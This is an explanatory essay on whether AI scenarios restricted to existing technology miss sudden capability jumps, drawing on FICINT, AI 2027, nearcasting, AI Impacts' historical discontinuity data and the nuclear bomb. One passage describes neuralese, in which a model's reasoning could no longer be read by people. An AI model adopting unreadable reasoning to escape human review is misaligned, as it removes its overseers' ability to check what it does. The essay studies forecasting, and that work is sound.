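# Do AI scenarios built only on existing technology miss sudden jumps in capability?

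## The "no vaporware" rule and how AI scenarios apply it

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence could develop over several years, usually with dates, a chain of causes and a few invented companies. Policymakers and safety researchers use these accounts to think ahead about future systems. Some scenario writers follow a "no vaporware" rule, which requires every technology in the scenario to already exist or be in development. Vaporware is computing slang for a product that a company announces but never ships. Readers can check the technologies in an anchored scenario, meaning one that follows the rule. The worry is that such a scenario necessarily leaves out any abrupt advance that nobody was working on when the author wrote it.

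The argument over the rule uses four terms. Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of progress. A discontinuity, or jump, is abrupt progress far above the past trend, measured by how many years that progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a new machine achieves overnight what would have taken twenty years at the old rate, that is a twenty-year discontinuity. Takeoff is the transition, slow or fast, from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable.

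The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has working definitions for two of these terms. It calls a takeoff discontinuous if a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to achieving artificial superintelligence in less than a month. It calls alignment scalable if somebody knows a method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals even after humans can no longer give accurate feedback.

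### Where the rule comes from

The phrase "no vaporware" comes from defence writing. *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction* (2020), by August Cole and P.W. Singer, describes useful fiction, or FICINT (short for "fictional intelligence"), which presents research findings through a plot and characters. Cole had covered the defence industry for the *Wall Street Journal*, and Singer works on technology and war at the think tank New America. Their model was their own novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a war between the United States and China.

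P.W. Singer and August Cole write that FICINT has no vaporware, so any technology or system in the story "must already exist or be in development". They think this restricts an author little, because most of what looks futuristic is already in use somewhere or being developed in a lab. The timeline must also be realistic. Beyond a generation or two, in their view, change could go in so many directions that the story becomes magic rather than science, and they mock war games that plan confidently into the 2080s. Authors must also show their sources, as they would in nonfiction. A hacker in such a story has to use a weakness that researchers have already exposed, rather than just type fast until the screen unlocks. The story should also be realistic about how badly technology works. In their second novel, *Burn-In*, an FBI agent wears glasses that pull data from face-recognition cameras, but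 her network still connects poorly with the older equipment of the Washington police.

In *Useful Fiction*, a 2022 interview with Anderson, Singer made the condition a little stricter, requiring every technology in *Ghost Fleet* to be already operating or at the prototype stage. He also mentioned the novel's 27 pages of endnotes. A funded plan can precede a working prototype by many years, so an author who requires a prototype learns of the technology that much later than one who accepts anything "in development".

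Cole and Singer devised FICINT to get research read by officials who ignore white papers, and they compare it to a fruit smoothie with spinach blended in. When the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission finished its 182-page report in 2020, its members feared that readers would ignore it until too late, so they opened it with a short story about a congressional staffer drafting legislation after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington. *Ghost Fleet* brought Cole and Singer invitations to brief more than 75 military and government organisations. They say that an admiral lost sleep over the book because one of its frightening scenarios involved his own programme and had an endnote, and that his remark to a colleague eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. Singer (2023) also told Congress that the purpose was to give research more impact, not to replace the white paper. The approach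 has spread to the UK, where the preface to *Stories From Tomorrow*, an anthology from the government's defence laboratory, adopts the "rules of the real" and the term "useful fiction".

None of this is evidence about accuracy, and Cole and Singer mostly don't claim that it is. They call FICINT "only one tool" and suggest that its greatest power may not be in predicting any single breakthrough. When Defense One (2026) launched their monthly column of short stories, Singer described them as "not predictions, but tools for better thinking". But Cole and Singer are not entirely consistent about this. In the 2020 article, they allow that FICINT can sometimes be an act of prediction, and they express confidence in *Burn-In*'s picture of future robots because every mention of one has a citation. A citation shows only that the robot, or a plan for it, exists.

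Nobody seems to have tested the method. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, an interviewer asked Singer and Cole (2025) which of the novel's ideas had proved prescient and which had not developed as anticipated. They named several successes but no failures, only a subject they wished they had given more room. The book's influence also makes its record harder to judge. The US Navy runs a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships under the name "Ghost Fleet", which Singer counts among the things that came true because of the book. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, an essay from a think tank on American diplomacy, reports on a review of foresight methods more broadly, which found little evidence that they work and little interest among practitioners in finding out.

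### Scenarios and forecasts

Whether accuracy is the right standard for a scenario depends on what the author set out to write. *3.1. Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), defines a scenario as a believable, internally consistent description of one way the world could turn out. Researchers often use several together to cover the range of uncertainty. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". However, IPCC (2007) noted that some studies call best-guess projections "scenarios".

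The distinction determines what counts as a mistake. A set of five scenarios covers the possibility of a sudden jump if one of them includes it. A single best guess that leaves out a jump may be right to treat it as unlikely, but a reader who prepares only for that guess will be unprepared if a jump comes.

Some of the best-known writing about AI is forecasting, by the IPCC's definitions. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) call *AI 2027* a scenario. It tells a month-by-month story of the arrival of superhuman AI, but they describe it as their best guess and give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. It is an unusual forecast because they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates, by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later.

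CFG, by contrast, built a set of scenarios. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, such as whether AI agents will speed up AI research at least threefold, and considered the 512 possible combinations of answers. They threw out the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, which they call "not predictive". Their initial list of 25 questions included a discontinuous takeoff, but they left it out of the nine because they judged that it mattered mostly by raising the chance of misalignment and so belonged further back in the chain of causes. So a set of scenarios can leave out a jump even without a "no vaporware" rule, because researchers have to keep the set manageable.

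### Three versions of the rule

Cole and Singer were writing about drones and satellites, which are easy to identify as distinct technologies. AI is harder to itemise. A future system may use familiar chips and a familiar training procedure and still do things that no present system does. Whether such a system meets the requirement to "already exist or be in development" depends on how one reads the rule. There are at least three readings, and the names used for them here are this reference's own.

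The parts version, which is the rule as Cole and Singer wrote it, requires every device or technique in the scenario to exist or be in development. The method version requires developers in the scenario to build AI with today's methods, which means training large neural networks on data and then rewarding them for good results, but it doesn't limit what the systems can do. The trend version requires measured rates of progress to continue, whatever inventions that takes.

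A scenario can satisfy one version of the rule and break another. For example, extending the falling price of computation fifteen years into the future is simple trend extrapolation, but the scenario fails the parts version because chipmakers may need manufacturing techniques that nobody has started developing.

*AI 2027* gives an example of the reverse. In its entry for March 2027, an invented company, OpenBrain, adopts a technique called neuralese. Language models usually reason at length by writing text and reading it back. Each token (a word or part of one) comes from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so it carries log₂(100,000), or roughly 16.6 bits of information. The model picks each token using an internal state of several thousand numbers. Neuralese feeds this state straight back into the model, which could pass along over 1,000 times as much information, but people could no longer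 simply read the reasoning.

Hao and colleagues at Meta had implemented neuralese in a 2024 paper, so the parts version allows it. *AI 2027* says that no leading company was known to be using it in its best models in 2025. It suggests that the gain was probably too small to justify slower training, since a model with neuralese cannot process many tokens in parallel, and it forecasts that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027. But the trend version does not support this part of the story. Agent-3, the new system that uses neuralese, goes on to speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress fourfold, and no rate measured by 2025 leads to that.

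### How AI writers apply them

The clearest statement of the method version is nearcasting, which Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2022. A nearcaster asks what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky adapted the word from nowcasting, as when an analyst estimates who would win an election held today.

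Karnofsky's example is an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems by trial and error on a wide range of tasks, with human approval as the reward. Its engineers may have better network designs than those of 2022, but they still know little about what goes on inside a model. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor getting there first. AI has many commercial uses by this point, but growth is not explosive (more than 30% a year, by Karnofsky's definition).

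Karnofsky hoped nearcasting would have several benefits, all of which he acknowledged were speculative. A concrete near-term scenario gives people a starting point for asking how a later world would differ. If transformative AI does come soon, the scenario's assumptions will roughly hold and people will have the least time to react, so thinking done in advance will be most useful in that case. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show how the conclusions change. Karnofsky didn't think this was a good way to learn from feedback, but he thought the field had few others. He conceded that people may reason badly about hypothetical futures, and he expected parts of any nearcast to look silly afterwards.

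Karnofsky also pointed out that if the world has hardly changed and transformative AI is a year away, the transition has to be very quick. Nearcasting therefore assumes a faster takeoff than he expects. He accepted this partly because one short, decisive period is easier to picture than a long run of small decisions, and partly because he thought early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. So although the rule looks conservative, in this case holding methods and surroundings fixed builds sudden change into the scenario.

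Trend-based scenarios start from measured quantities. Kokotajlo (2021), later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote one alone four years earlier, called *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then continued year by year to 2026, taking the earlier years as given. He observed that most authors arrange a story to reach an ending they already know, whereas events run from past to future. He took his figures from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, but made costs fall about 50% faster than she expected and had companies spend a little less. By 2025 in the scenario, better algorithms and data have cut the computation needed to train a giant model tenfold since 2020, and better hardware has made that computation ten times cheaper, so a billion-dollar training run now costs ten million. New abilities come mostly from combining known methods. For instance, developers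 combine a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning and reach the level of human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy.

A scenario built by repeatedly adding the most likely next year can omit a large jump in capability even when one will probably happen. Suppose, for illustration, that such a jump has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. The most likely version of each year contains no jump, so the scenario never includes one. Yet the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over five years and 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, over seven. Any single-path scenario written this way has the same problem, whether or not it follows a "no vaporware" rule.

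Kokotajlo and his four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in much the same way, one period after another to the end, and then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Through 2026, they rely heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027, they project faster growth because AI systems in the story are doing more and more of the AI research. They express this speedup as a multiplier, so that at 1.5, one week of work yields the algorithmic progress that would have taken a week and a half without AI. Diminishing returns also arrive sooner. If human researchers would have hit them after five to ten years, researchers with a 100-fold multiplier hit them after 18 to 37 days. The authors warn that the scenario is much less certain from 2027 on, and that the pace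 during that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

*AI 2027* draws on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of coding task AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. A system that can manage fifteen-minute tasks needs about 13 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which would take more than four years at four months each. In *AI 2027*, systems manage tasks of roughly that length by March 2027, about two years after publication, and the scenario states that this requires the trend to keep speeding up. Whether this breaks the trend version of the rule depends on which trend one means. The doubling time had already shortened once, and someone could call the shortening itself the trend. Two doubling times are thin evidence for that, but the trend version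 doesn't specify which curve an author must continue.

### What the rule buys and what it may cost

The rule is useful mainly because readers can look up the devices in the story. In the case of the sleepless admiral, the endnote gave an office a way to investigate a thriller's plot. Being able to check the devices also makes a story more credible, at least to officials who have seen many fanciful briefings. The rule also limits the author, who could reach any ending with enough invented devices. Cole and Singer contrast their approach with the CIA's after the attacks of September 2001. By their account, the agency invited Hollywood writers to advise it and got new film plots but little insight into terrorists. Still, even Kokotajlo, who limited himself to current methods and published cost estimates, admitted that he had to make up a good deal to reach the detail he wanted.

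The rule offers less protection than it seems to. *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), by Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel who teaches strategy, reviews *Ghost Fleet* and two other novels about a war between the United States and China. Jacobsen found that emerging technology has "a magical quality" in all three, especially cyberattacks and autonomous machines. *Ghost Fleet* ends with a shot from a railgun, a weapon that fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and the shot seems to more or less decide the war. The Navy was developing a railgun, so the novel follows the rule, but the Navy has since retired the programme, a decision Singer and Cole regret as premature. Checking that a weapon is in development does not establish that it will work, that anyone will buy it, or that it would win a war. Jacobsen adds that novelists who disclaim prediction while trying to shape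 policy should expect scrutiny of their ideas. Singer and Cole say they wrote the book as a warning against misplaced faith in technology.

A more serious objection is that the rule may exclude what matters most. Under the parts version, an author may not mention a technology until somebody has started working on it, however large its effects would be. Cole and Singer could reasonably answer that little of importance will be missing if the timeline is short and the author counts everything already in a lab. But that depends on how long technologies take to develop. A ten-year scenario would leave out any important technology that people start on and bring into use within those ten years. How often that happens is an empirical question, which we can't settle by arguing about good storytelling.

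History can show, at least in part, how well each version of the rule works. For every case, from nuclear weapons to protein structure prediction, the test finds the first year in which each version would have allowed a scenario to include the technology. The warning is the number of years from then until the technology arrived. The parts version allows a technology once an author could have cited a working example or a project to build one. The method version allows it once the methods then in ordinary use would have been enough, had people pushed them further. The trend version allows it once a measured rate, if continued, would have pointed to the technology at about the time it arrived. A version misses a technology if it would not have allowed it before it arrived.

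For example, the parts version of the rule allows neuralese from 2024, when the Meta paper came out. If companies adopted it in 2027, as in *AI 2027*, the parts version would have given three years' warning and the trend version none.

Governments and companies hide projects, so the parts version may admit a technology years earlier for an insider than for a member of the public, and the two dates need separate answers. The parts version also admits technologies that fail. The railgun passed it but never entered service, and many of the ideas in laboratories in any given year will fail too. An author who may use all of them gets early warning of nearly everything but can't tell which technologies to prepare for.

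## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

A scenario that continues past rates of progress will miss any technology that suddenly jumps ahead of its trend. How much this matters depends on how often such jumps happen. The best-known attempt to find out is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a small research group that kept extending it until 2020. Its main authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. (Kokotajlo later wrote *What 2026 looks like*.) They wanted a base rate, the frequency of jumps in technology generally, as a starting point for judging how likely one is in AI.

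### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from readers, who could earn a bounty for good ones, and some from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then had to choose a metric for each technology they pursued. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, to explain why this is difficult. A new gin might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt, and one of these could jump without the others. The choice depended heavily on which historical figures the researchers could find.

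They then estimated the rate of progress leading up to each new data point. They assumed progress was linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year), unless the data very clearly followed some other curve. If growth seemed to have sped up, they adopted the faster rate only after two surprising points in a row.

The size of a jump, in years, is the time the progress since the last data point would have taken at the past rate, minus the time it took. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 200 ÷ 2 = 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms. If a measure has been doubling every ten years, a sudden tenfold gain is log₂(10), or about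 3.3 doublings, which equals about 33 years of progress at the old rate.

The formula compares each gain with the time since the last one, so catching up with the trend doesn't count as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero.

The last step was to judge which discontinuities were robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, even an apparent jump of several centuries' progress may fail this test. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that the data surely contained many small errors, but that she would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three robust cases.

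### What the investigation found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years ahead of trend, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. But only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust. Ten events produced all the robust jumps of more than a century, which occurred in 12 trends (32%).

| Event | Year | Measure | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
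| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
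| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress. The average trend had about 0.001 of these jumps per year, which gives a single trend roughly a 1% chance of one during a ten-year scenario. But a scenario usually depends on more than one trend. If it relied on twenty independent trends, each with this average rate, the chance of at least one such jump in ten years would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

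That calculation treats all of history alike, but most of the jumps came after 1800, perhaps because progress was faster or because records are better. Grace saw no obvious increase since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused a robust jump of more than ten years, seven had happened by 1960.

The number of jumps also varied widely with the kind of measure. AI Impacts used the term "product feature" for a quality of a usable object that is good to have but isn't the main point, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no jumps in measures of overall value, such as the real price of books, but it included only three of these, and they were the hardest to measure.

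The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how narrow a jump can be. It was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend in how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month. An AI system could make a huge jump on one test but only a modest one in the value of the work it does. A scenario about AI's effects on the economy therefore needs different evidence from a scenario about test scores.

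### Jumps and changes of rate

Grace noticed that jumps often came at the start of a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed rate sharply at some point, and in 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for instance, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised the record temperature for superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance) from around 30 to over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and AI Impacts estimated the new rate at 5.7.

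A change in the rate of progress can matter more to a forecaster than the jump itself. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record that was 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, so the jump equaled about 300 miles per hour. The record then began rising by 129 miles per hour each year. At that rate, the additional 113 miles per hour each year would add up to more than the original jump within three years. A scenario that missed the jump but quickly adopted the new rate would do much better than one that included the jump but went back to the old rate.

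Grace concluded that anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, but she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Part of the link between jumps and later fast progress may come from how jumps are measured. Suppose progress speeds up from 2 units a year to 50, and historians have a figure only every five years. The first new figure will be 250 units higher, which is 125 years of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives a 120-year jump even though only the rate changed. The pattern also has clear exceptions. For example, nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

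Later work with larger datasets gives Grace's observation some support. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. The AI data includes 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks. In all nine fields, new records came in bursts separated by long plateaus. The more attempts people had made since the last record, the more further attempts they were likely to need to set the next one.

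Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a simple model in which each attempt either starts from scratch or changes one component of the best existing solution. Once somebody improves a component, the search moves on to another, where improvement may still be easy, so one record tends to lead to others. The model reproduces the bursts for almost any mix of the two kinds of attempt. It also implies that progress is fairly predictable in the short run but very unpredictable in the long run, because early luck compounds and can leave two tasks in the same field far apart.

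AI fits the same pattern as the other eight fields, which is some evidence against treating it as a special case. But Yin and Wang count every record, however small, and measure time in attempts rather than years, so we can't use their results to estimate how often a field gains a decade's progress at once. If AI researchers make many more attempts each year than they used to, a plateau of a thousand attempts could pass quickly.

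By contrast, advances in commercial products often happen suddenly. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as an advance. Of these advances, 77.8% were over in a single year. On average, the first year of an advance accounted for 79.3% of the improvement over three years.

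So a big step in an electronic component was usually not the start of a run. The second figure overstates this somewhat, because M'Hamdi and Jeong began each three-year period with a year already known to have a large gain. That year was likely to supply well over a third of the total. A 26% step is also tiny compared with the jumps in Grace's list, and small steps may behave differently from large ones.

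M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether market data help predict advances. For 204 capabilities, they compared forecasts based only on the past record with forecasts that added twenty indicators of the range of products on sale and the competition among manufacturers. The extra indicators didn't improve the forecasts. This is weak evidence that an inventory of existing technology won't reveal when the next advance is due, although projects still in a laboratory might be more informative than products already on sale.

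Forecasters can still make use of uneven progress. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested forecasting models on 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and computer monitors. They held back the last five years of data for each technology and found that a model with flat periods and sudden steps predicted those years better than smooth curves did, including the steady exponential growth of Moore's law. But they counted any improvement as a step, so a technology could move in steps without ever getting ahead of its long-run trend.

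### The choice of trends and curves

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 38 trends are far from a random sample. It described its percentages as at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. There was also some bias the other way, because it covered several trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in other years.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged, mostly from reading the Wikipedia articles, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust jump, which gives 4 in 50, or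 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

The 8% comes from one person's quick judgments and a guess. Sempere thought the test for robustness was too strict, because it excludes real jumps that are poorly documented. He was surprised, for example, that the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press didn't qualify. In the comments on his post, a member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that some of his entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, so the rate for any single technology should be lower. The commenter also thought AI might be better compared with the broad entries, in which case the higher rate would apply. Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30%, but said he hadn't reached the number in a principled way.

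The choice of curve can matter even more than the choice of trends. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had roughly six times the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the navy's ships as the trend because the researchers had no long series for ships in general. This seems reasonable, because three years earlier the largest ship in the world had been only slightly bigger than the largest warship. If warships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 407 years in weight.

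But warship sizes fit a hyperbola better. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when ships would be infinitely large. Since the curve passes through every possible size by 1869, no ship from 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it. The jump therefore shrinks from about 400 years to 11 for tonnage (or about 13 for weight). In the navy's own series, the number of tonnage jumps of over ten years falls from eleven to none.

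The hyperbola makes the history look smooth, but it would have been a terrible forecast because it reaches infinite ship size in 1869. On many measures, nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The ship was a commercial failure, and its holds were apparently never full. Two authors with the same figures in 1858 could both have followed the trend version of the "no vaporware" rule, with one expecting slightly bigger ships and the other expecting ships to grow without limit.

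How far a technology jumped ahead of its trend can depend on how progress is measured. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere looked at the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if he measured progress in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if he counted each halving of the time as equal progress. The second trend is fairly clearly more sensible, because the first would eventually have predicted negative travel times. For a new technology with a short record, it is often unclear which trend to use.

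### Whether AI fits the pattern

AI Impacts included two series from AI and found no ten-year jump in either. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that has chess programs play each other on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, including in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and newspapers widely treated the win as a turning point. The largest jump was four years, in 2008, partly because the association switched to faster computers.

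The other case is AlexNet, the neural network usually credited with starting the boom in deep learning. In 2010 and 2011, every team in the annual ImageNet competition mislabelled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. However, the trend was based on only two earlier competitions, which is hardly enough to predict the 2012 result.

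Two series are very little evidence, and both predate today's language models. AI also moves so fast that a jump could change the world and still be far too small to count when jumps are measured in years of progress. METR found that the length of coding tasks AI can do doubled every seven months. At that rate, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or an increase of roughly 145,000 times, so even a moderate jump would mean going straight from systems that can do one-hour tasks to systems that can do tasks of more than 70 working years.

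A commenter on Sempere's post gave a similar example about spending. Suppose the US government had secretly spent a trillion dollars over five years building an AI system, when the largest known projects cost about a hundred million. That is ten thousand times as much, but AI companies were increasing their use of computation so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead. The commenter took this as a reason to think a large jump in AI was unlikely, but it could equally justify a threshold smaller than ten years, since losing four years of warning would matter a lot.

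Some of the most important AI capabilities may also fall outside the investigation. When a metric starts at zero, its past rate of progress is zero, so the first success is infinitely many years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats this as a separate phenomenon, because it presumably happens once for every metric that starts at zero. That is a sensible way to study trends, but scenario writers have to worry about these cases, in which a machine does something no machine has done before.

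*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, nevertheless applies the investigation to AI, citing it as evidence that the base rate of jumps is fairly low. The paper adds that progress in AI depends on solving many subproblems together. A breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks, so overall progress is smoother than progress on each part. People also tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves fewer big ones for later. As a counterargument, the paper reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that improvements in AI could help produce further improvements. Progress could then accelerate so quickly that it would amount to a jump in calendar time.

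The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, came to a similar view with less confidence. It concluded from statistical studies of past benchmark results that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible, and that the evidence was very limited. It also warned that nobody can forecast rare conceptual breakthroughs by extending a trend. Even after such a breakthrough, developers might need years to make it work at scale. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggested that AI is behaving like earlier technologies as long as forecasts based on scale keep working, and probably isn't if they fail abruptly in several areas at once. Makrehchi offered no measurements but thought there were signs of both.

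A commenter on Sempere's post raised a more basic objection. With enough hindsight and old records, the commenter wrote, a historian can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter thought it mattered less whether a few specialists had watched a number rise than whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily for centuries, but their arrival in Mexico was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had tried to avoid this mistake. He had counted radar as a jump even though engineers improved it in many small stages during the Second World War, partly because German submarines became so much less effective once the Allies had it.

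## Nuclear weapons: a jump from newly discovered physics

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a technology that no trend pointed to. It is also a hard case for the "no vaporware" rule because it depends on nuclear fission, which was still undiscovered seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Why the first bombs were so powerful

An ordinary explosive releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms. Nuclear reactions change the atoms' nuclei, which store far more energy. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and uranium about 80 million. Even the poorest nuclear source on the list, tritium, holds about 580,000 megajoules, roughly 4,000 times as much as the richest chemical fuel, hydrogen, which holds 142.

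Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits in two and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. These can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost.

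Frisch and Peierls (1940), refugee physicists working in Britain, wrote the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* in secret for the government. They calculated that in a lump of uranium-235 well above the critical mass, the number of neutrons would multiply by e (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, which is roughly e⁵⁶. One neutron could therefore start a chain reaction that split them all in about 56 × 4 = 224 billionths of a second, if the metal held together that long.

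In practice the metal flies apart first. Frisch and Peierls gave a rough formula for the energy released before that happens: E = 0.2M(r²/τ²)(√(r/r₀) − 1), where M is the mass of uranium, r its radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the four billionths of a second. The last factor is zero at the critical radius and grows with r, so the yield rises steeply with size. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite and that a one-kilogram bomb would release about 500 times less energy.

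New technologies often start out only slightly better than old ones. Grace gave the example of jet-powered cars. The first ones to beat piston-engined cars were not much faster, but they kept improving. Grace argued that nuclear weapons couldn't start this way, because a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and done a little research every year, they would have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having very powerful ones.

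A reader of Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart early, and the American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was still powerful for its weight, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in the 1940s. The memorandum suggests that building one then would have been pointless. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb using slowed neutrons would burst after about a ten-thousandth of a second, having released about as much energy as ordinary high explosive.

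The 7,000-year jump in AI Impacts' list comes from comparing explosives by weight. Ninth-century gunpowder was about half as powerful as TNT. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, was about 1.8 times as powerful as TNT, so explosives had improved 3.6-fold in roughly 1,140 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. By weight, it was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT and 2,500 times as powerful as hexanitrobenzene. At the old rate, that last gain would have taken 1,140 × log(2,500)/log(3.6), or about 7,000 years.

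AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tried a straight-line trend and an exponential one that left out gunpowder. Both still put the jump at more than three thousand years of progress. The comparison slightly understates the jump, because it counts the weight of the whole nuclear weapon but only the filling of a conventional one.

### What an author could have known, and when

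By the early twentieth century, physicists knew that atoms held a great deal of energy, because radium gave off heat for years without burning, but they didn't know how to release that energy quickly. A book review in the New Statesman (2025) quotes Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the nucleus, as saying in 1916 that no method existed and that he hoped nobody would find one until "man is living at peace with his neighbours".

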